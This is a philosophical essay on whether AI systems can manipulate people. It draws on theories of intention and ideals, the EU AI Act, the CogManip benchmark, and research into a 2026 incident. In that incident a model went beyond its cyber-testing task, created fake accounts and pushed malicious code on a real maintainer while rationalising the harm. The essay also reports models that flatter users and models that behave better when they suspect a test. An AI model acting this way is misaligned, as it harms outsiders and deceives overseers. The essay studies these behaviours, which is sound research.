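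To detect indifference, Klenk initially suggests working out what a system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that particular user, and comparing this with what it did produce. A discrepancy would be a sign of manipulation. The test would probably catch a chatbot that praises a terrible business plan. But the politician would pass, because an honest campaigner might use exactly the same arguments. The test would also flag a chatbot that got its facts wrong, even if it was trying to inform people.

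### Looking to the designer

If it is strange to call software indifferent, we could ask instead whether the people who built or used it cared enough. Klenk describes automated tools that test several versions of a web page and install the one that does best. A shop owner who uses one may only want higher sales, but the winning page may contain a trick that makes customers buy things they don't want. Klenk thinks she may have acted manipulatively even though she didn't intend to trick anyone, because she didn't care how the page increased sales.

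This approach avoids attributing attitudes to software and identifies someone to blame, but it has more trouble with designers who do care. Suppose a company tests a chatbot thoroughly for flattery, finds none, and releases it, but the chatbot flatters users anyway. The users are just as misled even though no one was indifferent.

Pepp and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the manipulator from whoever is responsible. In their view, the algorithm can be the manipulator, while the company has a duty to take precautions before releasing it. The philosopher Allen Wood holds that there can be manipulation without a manipulator. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) develops a related idea by distinguishing *manipulative* behavior from *manipulated* behavior. On this account, people's behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and since technology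 can enable injustice, it can manipulate us. This would let us recognise victims without first finding a culprit, but we would need a theory of injustice.

### Graff's alternative

Graff thinks it is better not to rest the case against social media on manipulation. In his example, Alice scrolls through a social network and sees photos of her friends at parties. She becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The network's algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

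Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude, and Graff finds three places to look for one:

- **The company.** Philosophers disagree about whether groups can have intentions. Even if they can, companies control their public statements too carefully for these to be good evidence, and the statements are often vague. Google has advised app developers on how to maximise revenue, for example, but this doesn't reveal what kinds of influence it has in mind.
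- **Its employees.** A harm may be foreseeable for the company as a whole even though no single employee could have foreseen it, in which case no employee intended it.
- **The algorithm.** It is so controversial to attribute mental states to algorithms that critics of social media shouldn't make their case depend on it.

The last of these arguments is weaker against functional intention, which involves no claim about consciousness. But to show that an algorithm has a functional intention, critics would need to know how it would behave if certain outcomes were guaranteed, and platforms usually keep their methods secret.

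Graff instead proposes an *autonomy risk view*, on which online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. Autonomy here requires at least that people can act for good reasons and that their choices fit their broader commitments. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One concert makes little difference, but if the network keeps influencing her through passing moods, her plans may no longer have much effect on how she spends those evenings.

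On this view, wrongful influence resembles negligence. If a housing company's negligence causes a building to collapse on its tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. We can also object to the influence without proving that a particular user lost autonomy, just as we can object to a landlord exposing a tenant to asbestos even if the tenant hasn't developed cancer. Graff takes no position on whether to call such influence manipulation.

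On this view, OpenAI probably took a wrongful risk in releasing the flattering version of ChatGPT, even if nobody intended the flattery, because some of its staff had misgivings about that version and the company could have delayed the release. Many cases will be less clear, since autonomy comes in degrees and Graff offers warning signs rather than a precise threshold.

He also acknowledges that anyone who ignores the influencer's state of mind has to defend their own standard for what counts as a good belief or a fitting emotion, whereas Noggle can rely on the manipulator's standard.

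### The European Union's prohibition

EU lawmakers faced the same choice when they wrote the AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

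In *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Arthur Cox concludes from the words "or the effect" that the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI doesn't require intention. But the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, largely remove the conflict by treating a technique as purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to undermine people's free choice or if it "objectively" aims to. Under the guidelines, neither the company nor the system has to intend harm.

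According to the Commission, the ban can therefore apply to a system that manipulates people without any human intending it to. It gives the examples of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them, and one that learns them because they get better ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. However, the ban does not apply to "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

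This resembles the explanatory condition, with an added test of the designer's care. A system that manipulates people because doing so earned it good ratings easily meets the explanatory condition. The Commission's example about training data is harder to classify because it isn't clear when manipulation copied from the data stops being incidental.

The requirement of significant harm keeps the ban narrow, much as a requirement of intention might have. A recommender that gets people to watch one more episode than they meant to is unlikely to violate it. *Recital 29* of the Act adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative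 interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without rolling back any existing prohibitions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists two new prohibitions, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados.

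The new bans show how a law can judge a system by its designer's care, though they don't concern manipulation. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the bans cover systems built to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it because the provider has not put reasonable safety measures in place. A similar rule for manipulation would come close to Graff's view.

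### Scoring manipulative conduct

Researchers who measure manipulation often score what a model does, so they don't have to settle whether it has intentions. *CogManip*, a large example, contains 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between emotional support, decisions with unclear rules, social issues, consumer advice and life planning. Each of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, played an assistant in every scenario, with GPT-4o as the user, for a total of 13,000 conversations.

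After each four-turn conversation, a version of GPT-4o scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. It also rated how well the simulated user had kept an independent judgment, from 0 to 1.

Four models averaged more than 30 points for manipulation: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four rank high on a public leaderboard of general ability, but so does GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so greater ability doesn't necessarily mean more manipulation. The most common strategies, each averaging over 3 points, were excessive flattery and empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and presenting a fixed conclusion as neutral advice. The judge never found a model flatly denying a user's experiences. Fabricated facts, false claims of authority and insincere concessions were rare, but the simulated user's independence fell most steeply as scores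 for these strategies rose.

Higher manipulation scores went with less independence (a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario). This isn't strong evidence about real people, because the same judge gave both ratings and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30–60% of the time when the assistant exploited the user's weaknesses.

*CogManip* also uses a model's written plans to score its conduct. The prompt gives each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's vulnerabilities. Before each reply, the model has to write a private analysis of how it will pursue the goal. The judge reads this analysis and has instructions to score even a slight tactic if the model planned it in the analysis and then carried it out.

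There is good reason to look beyond the replies, because Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and we can't tell which from the words alone. But the benchmark supplies both the goal and the request for a strategy, so it gives better evidence of how models manipulate when someone has given them a reason to than of whether they would do so on their own.

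A follow-up experiment with 4,000 conversations varied the models' goals. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, respectively. When they told it to steer the user, prolong the conversation or increase dependence, these scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user barely changed under either instruction. DeepSeek's emotional tactics therefore seem to have depended on its goal, which is some evidence that it was using them as means.

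One result raises doubts about the scoring. DeepSeek's score for disguising its guidance as neutral advice rose when the researchers told the model to avoid guiding the user. *CogManip* suggests that the increase may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. If so, the judge sometimes mistook neutral advice for disguised guidance.

Human ratings don't fully settle such doubts. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two rating each one. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the AI judge's were mostly between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones, though *CogManip* treats the correlation as strong support for the judge's reliability.

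## Whether functional intention can replace departure from one's own ideals

Noggle's 1996 account would be easier to apply to software if functional intention could replace the departure condition, because researchers can calculate a functional intention or test for it. There is a fairly simple argument that it can't, at least by itself:

1. The departure condition requires the influencer to aim at a state of the target's mind and to hold a standard that this state fails to meet.
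2. Functional intention supplies the aim.
3. The only ranking of outcomes in the formal model is the agent's utility.
4. An optimal policy never falls short by that ranking.
5. So the model has no place for a departure from the agent's own standard, unless we add something to it.

People who side with Baron or Barnhill would reject the departure condition, so they would have no need to replace it. The claim that functional intention supplies the aim is roughly true, although the definitions miss some means, such as polarisation that earns clicks only if the recommender keeps showing political posts. A better definition might include these means, but it would still identify only the recommender's aim. The argument therefore depends mostly on its claims about utility.

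### Could utility be the standard?

An agent's utility ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them, while its ideals rank states of mind by how good they are as beliefs, desires or emotions. A manipulator can want someone to be in a state of mind that is worse by his own ideals. Iago would rather have Othello deluded than well informed, although he knows that accurate beliefs are better as beliefs.

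One could try to build the ideal into the utility function. Ward and colleagues allow a model to contain several utility variables, whose expected sum the agent maximises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gains 5 units of utility if a user comes back and loses 2 if she believes that a bad plan is good. If it flatters her, she believes in the plan and always comes back, for a total of 5 − 2 = 3. If it is honest, she comes back 40% of the time, for an expected total of 2, so the chatbot flatters her. If she were certain to believe in the plan anyway, honesty would also yield 3, so the chatbot intends her false belief. It therefore intends something that lowers one of its own utility variables, which looks a lot like a departure from its ideal.

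But if the developers remove the penalty, the chatbot still flatters her for the same purpose, and no part of its utility now counts against her false belief. If the penalty had been its standard, removing it would have made a manipulative chatbot innocent. That can't be right, and Iago is manipulative even though he has no such penalty. A penalty also need not express a standard for anyone's mind. The developers might deduct 2 for long replies only because they cost more to produce.

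Total utility doesn't help, because an agent's total utility favours every outcome the agent intends. This follows from the requirement that no smaller set of outcomes would do. The reference policy is worth less than the agent's actual policy when we leave an intended outcome out of the set, and at least as much when we put it back. Guaranteeing the outcome must therefore have raised the reference policy's value. In the example, guaranteeing the outcome raised the value of honesty from 2 to 3, even after the penalty.

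A badly trained system can fall short of its utility function, for instance by recommending videos that nobody watches. But that failure doesn't show whether the viewers' states of mind are faulty.

The argument does overlook one thing. A subjective model also contains the agent's probabilities, and these come close to providing a standard for beliefs.

### What the system believes

Suppose a seller thinks there is a 90% chance that a roof leaks and wants the buyer to be sure that it doesn't. To count this as a departure from the seller's own ideals, we only have to add that a belief should match the truth as the influencer sees it. We are adding this rule ourselves, but the seller could hardly reject it, because anyone who believes that the roof leaks is committed to thinking that people who believe otherwise are mistaken.

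The formal definition of deception already makes a comparison of this kind. We could test for deception by giving the system its own stake in whether its claim is true. For example, an AI system that sells houses might tell buyers that a roof is sound. If the same system sets aside $10,000 for the roof when we ask it to budget for repairs to that house, it is steering buyers towards a belief that it doesn't act on itself. The test would also catch a seller that lied about a roof that turns out to be fine, because the budget shows what the seller thought.

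Some emotions also depend on beliefs. Othello's jealousy would be fitting only if Desdemona had been unfaithful. Iago doesn't believe she was, so the jealousy is faulty by Iago's own standard. But two campaigners could agree on every fact about an insult and still disagree about how angry people should be. We can't tell from their beliefs about those facts which of them is stirring up more anger than she thinks the insult deserves.

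The comparison also requires the system to have a belief about the roof. If its repair budget changes whenever we reword the request, it may have no settled belief, and it could then mislead buyers without departing from anything it believes.

### Whether the reason would move the system

Dowding's rule against appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept suggests a standard that covers more than beliefs. We could check whether a system accepts a reason by having it make the same decision for itself and seeing whether the reason affects its choice.

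Suppose a shopping assistant tells customers that only two coffee machines are left. We then put the same model in charge of buying supplies for an office and tell it that a product the office doesn't need is down to its last two units. If the model ignores the low stock, it has been giving customers a reason to buy that it doesn't treat as a reason in its own decisions. The statement about stock may be true, so a test that looked only for false beliefs would miss this inconsistency.

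One problem is that people often give good advice for reasons that wouldn't move them. An atheist might remind a Catholic friend who is about to order a steak that it is Good Friday. The date gives him no reason to avoid steak, but he is helping her do what she thinks she should. A doctor may tell a patient with kidney disease to avoid a painkiller that the doctor takes herself. The problem is worse with software. A chatbot has no kidneys, and it can't miss its children or run out of savings, so many of the best reasons it can give people couldn't apply to it.

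We could instead have the system choose on behalf of someone in the target's position. This is closer to Noggle's account, which concerns what the influencer considers ideal for the target. But a system that shops for someone usually has instructions about what that person wants. If it ignores the stock level, it may just be following those instructions, so we couldn't tell whether it has a standard of its own.

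### What the system endorses when asked

We can also ask a language model about its standards. Suppose a language-learning app sends messages meant to raise a user's worry about missing a lesson to 7 on a ten-point scale. In a separate conversation, we describe the user to the model behind the app and ask how worried she is and how worried she should be. Its answers are 2 and 1. These are the numbers we need to apply Noggle's account, since the app is trying to move her from 1 point above the model's ideal to 6 points above it. The same method could work for desires and attention.

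But the answers may not reflect how the model behaves. A developer can train a model to recite standards it doesn't follow, just as a company can print a code of conduct that nobody follows. We need some evidence that the standards a model endorses are related to what it does.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. One was Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the assigned task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures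 in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the testing software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was within the task's scope.

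After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even after all 16, it still attacked in every run. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behavior in just three models.

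### Did Mythos 5 depart from a standard?

The gap shows that a model can do something it describes as harmful when asked. However, the questions were about harm and scope, which are standards for the model's conduct. The departure condition concerns standards for the maintainer's state of mind, so the researchers would also have needed to ask what the maintainer ought to believe about the accounts.

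Mythos 5 had created the accounts itself, so if it wanted the maintainer to think they belonged to independent people, it was trying to cause a belief that it had every reason to consider false. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the test. If it believed the maintainer was a simulated character, it may not have been trying to mislead anyone, much as an actor doesn't lie to the other actors on stage. But it is hard to tell whether it believed this. In a larger set of simulated scenarios, models often described the services they were using as real in one part of a run and as simulated in another. A definition that relies on the system's own beliefs is hard to apply in these cases.

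It's also unclear whether the model's disapproval of harming people influenced what it did. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably find even three concerning. Still, the drop suggests that Mythos 5 could respond to someone else's prohibition, even though its own judgement that the attack would hurt someone had no visible effect.

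The larger set of scenarios, 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, gives a similar impression. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5. In runs where the models held back, Opus 5's written reasoning mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, while Mythos 5's mainly cited practical obstacles. So there is better, though not conclusive, evidence that Opus 5 has a standard that affects its behavior. Newer Anthropic models more often suspect that they are being tested for alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend), and Opus 5 may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

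Järviniemi and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. The other is "motivated reasoning", in which the model reasons its way to whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

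Motivated reasoning would be better evidence of a standard than a failure of training to generalize, because people who don't care whether they are hurting someone have no need to persuade themselves that they aren't. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in a simulated replication of a separate incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. This could mean that a standard was affecting their reasoning, but the environment was in fact simulated, so the models may just have noticed. In AISI's replays, only 11–57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so in many of them the model had not raised any harm that it would need to explain away.

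### Failing to use what it knows

A gap between answers and behavior can also occur where there is no standard to violate. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small language model, in a simple grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

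They estimated what the model believed about its situation from its internal activations, and how much it valued each position from its choices. They then defined the belief-action gap as

*R* = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action it took)

where both expectations use the model's estimated beliefs. If the best move were worth 3 by the model's own lights and it made a move worth 1, the gap would be 2. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's choices in new situations after reasoning, where random guessing among four moves would get 25%.

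When the model walked into a wall, it had the information to avoid the wall and failed to use it, which nobody would call a departure from its ideals. Mythos 5 may have failed to use its judgement about harm in the same way. One reason to doubt this is that a simple failure to use information should cause errors in all directions, whereas the invalid arguments about the maintainer all supported continuing the attack.

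The measure infers the model's values from its choices, so it can't detect a departure from a standard. A standard that the model always ignored wouldn't show up in the inferred values. Someone who inferred Iago's values from his choices would conclude that he values deluding Othello, and would find no gap between those values and his actions.

Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model would make if they interrupted its reasoning. That move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model also stated a decision in its reasoning, the move had nearly always settled before then. If larger models work similarly, they may write some of their justifications after making the choice, so we should be careful about treating those justifications as the standard that guided it.

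### Whether the message follows the merits

We could vary the merits of what a system recommends and see whether its message changes, instead of asking the system about its standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moti Gorin's view that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant obviously fails to track reasons, and we can find this out without deciding what it believes.

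The experiment has to hold the system's reward fixed. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear the first. Suppose a hospital's chatbot quotes survival rates for profitable operations and fatality rates for the rest. If the profitable operations also happen to be the better ones, only a comparison between good and bad operations that earn the same would show that the chatbot's choice of statistic depends on profit rather than on how good the operation is.

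A lack of variation is evidence of indifference, which Klenk's account requires. It isn't enough to show departure from one's own ideals, because a system that praises everything may have no opinion about any of it. Some knowing manipulators would also pass the test. One example involves three sellers who earn the same commission on a good warranty and a poor one.

| | Good warranty | Poor warranty |
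|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | Cites the cost of repairs | Advises against it |
| Indifferent seller | Says that responsible people buy it | Says that responsible people buy it |
| Knowing manipulator | Cites the cost of repairs | Says that responsible people buy it |

The knowing manipulator's message does change with the merits of his case, since he turns to guilt only when he has no good argument. Of the three, he is the clearest manipulator on Noggle's account, but a test that checked only whether the message varies would miss him. The test should therefore examine how the message changes. If a system puts more pressure on people when its case is weaker, it can at least tell weak cases from strong ones.

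Even this pattern may have a simpler explanation: the system learned that guilt persuades people to buy poor warranties and that the cost of repairs doesn't. It would then be responding to what increases sales, as the model in Williams and Carroll's experiment learned to target users who liked red. To rule this out, we would have to observe the system when it isn't selling anything. If it rejects the same poor warranties when managing a customer's savings, it is more plausible that it knew they were poor when it sold them.

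All four additions have the same difficulty, which is that a successful manipulator's standard has no effect on the manipulation, so evidence for the standard has to come from the rest of the manipulator's behavior. We usually have plenty of such evidence about people, and we would assume they have standards even without it. It is disputed whether any amount of this evidence would be enough to show that an AI system has standards.

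### Does an AI system have standards of its own?

Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems, and they respond by defining intention behaviorally. Interpretationism would support a similar approach to standards. On this philosophical view, a system has a belief or a goal if attributing it makes the best sense of the system's behavior as a whole.

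The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended a view of this kind, gave the example of a chess program. Its play led a rival programmer to remark that it thought it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the program stated this rule, but the remark described its play well. If a pattern of moves can justify this "should", a pattern of judgements could presumably justify a similar claim about a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot marks down flattery when it grades other models' replies, removes it from drafts and warns users about it, however anyone phrases the request. An interpretationist could say that it holds a standard against flattery even if it flatters its own users, just as we say that people who criticise gossip hold a standard against it even if they gossip themselves.

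The opposing view is that training a system to maximise reward gives it habits but no standards. The system criticises flattery where graders have rewarded criticism, and it flatters where users have rewarded flattery. Neither habit has more authority than the other, so when the system flatters someone, it isn't departing from any standard of its own. The explanation that good behaviour carried over to questions but not to long tasks fits this view well, because Mythos 5 would have had one habit for questions and another for long tasks.

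GPT-4o shows how hard this is to settle. It flattered its users in April 2025, and *CogManip* later used a version of it to score flattery by other models. Those scores could reflect the stable disposition to disapprove of flattery that an interpretationist is looking for. But the researchers told the model which strategies to score, so it may have been applying their standard rather than its own.

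The fact that an AI system's standards come from training doesn't show that they aren't its own. Parents praise and scold children for years, and we still think adults have standards of their own. What happens afterwards seems to matter more, particularly whether the standard can correct the person's other habits. Someone who gossips and then notices that she is doing what she criticises in others may be embarrassed, stop, or make an excuse. If she never did any of these things, we would wonder whether she meant her criticism.

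Interpretationists need a condition like this too. Otherwise, the best interpretation of Mythos 5 might be that it thinks people shouldn't harm outsiders unless a task requires it. This interpretation fits both its answers and its attacks, and it implies that Mythos 5 didn't depart from its own ideals. More generally, if we always choose the standard that best fits everything a system does, we will tend to choose one that the system meets.

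Researchers could test for self-correction more directly. In AISI's experiment, the model either continued the task or answered questions, so it never had to act after seeing its own answer. Researchers could add that answer to the summary and see whether the attacks stopped. They would need a comparison in which the same words came from another model, because Mythos 5 might respond to any strong statement against attacking. If its own answer had a lasting effect across many tasks, including tasks where it lost reward by complying, they could reasonably say that it had a standard. On the present evidence, it seems doubtful that Mythos 5 has one, at least for harm to outsiders.

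### A system that sincerely holds bad standards

Now suppose that an AI system has standards, but bad ones. A company trains a companion chatbot to think that loneliness is an illness, that constant conversation is the cure, and that healthy people feel anxious away from their companion. The chatbot makes its users anxious about logging off, and the company profits.

This chatbot would pass all four tests. It believes what it tells people, and the same considerations would move it if it were choosing for someone in the user's position. When asked separately, it says users ought to be anxious. Its messages vary with what it takes to be the merits, since it puts more pressure on people who seem to be neglecting their treatment. On an influencer-relative account, it is like the sincere zealot and doesn't manipulate anyone.

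The result is more worrying for machines than for people because developers can choose what a model learns to endorse. A salesman may talk himself into believing in a useless product, but he can't do this at will. If a law against manipulation judged a model by its own ideals, companies could comply by training models to hold worse ones.

Defenders of influencer-relative accounts can reply, as Noggle does about the sincere racist, that not every bad influence is manipulation. This reply is consistent, but a regulator who wanted to protect lonely users would then need a concept other than manipulation.

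They can also look at the company. If its managers think the anxiety is unhealthy, they are using the chatbot to try to cause a state of mind that is faulty by their own standards. They manipulate the users as a cynical party leader manipulates voters by sending out a sincere preacher. This verdict seems right, and it removes the loophole for companies that know what they are doing. It doesn't cover managers who share the chatbot's beliefs or who never considered whether the anxiety was healthy.

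A more ambitious reply is that a standard shouldn't excuse an influencer who holds it only because it is convenient. AISI's researchers became suspicious of Mythos 5's arguments because they all favoured finishing the task. One could examine standards similarly by training copies of the chatbot with a reward for getting users to log off. If these copies came to think constant conversation was the illness, the original's standard was probably a product of its reward, and a defender could refuse to count it. This rule would also deal with the salesman and the child who sulks because he thinks his wishes matter most.

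The drawback is that people could no longer apply the rule to their own conduct, as Noggle wanted, since they rarely know why they hold their standards. But developers and outside testers can examine a chatbot and retrain it, so the chatbot doesn't need to be able to apply the rule to itself. This makes the rule about convenient standards easier to accept for machines. It also removes one of Noggle's main reasons for using the influencer's ideals, so the case for using them would depend mostly on the comparison with lying.
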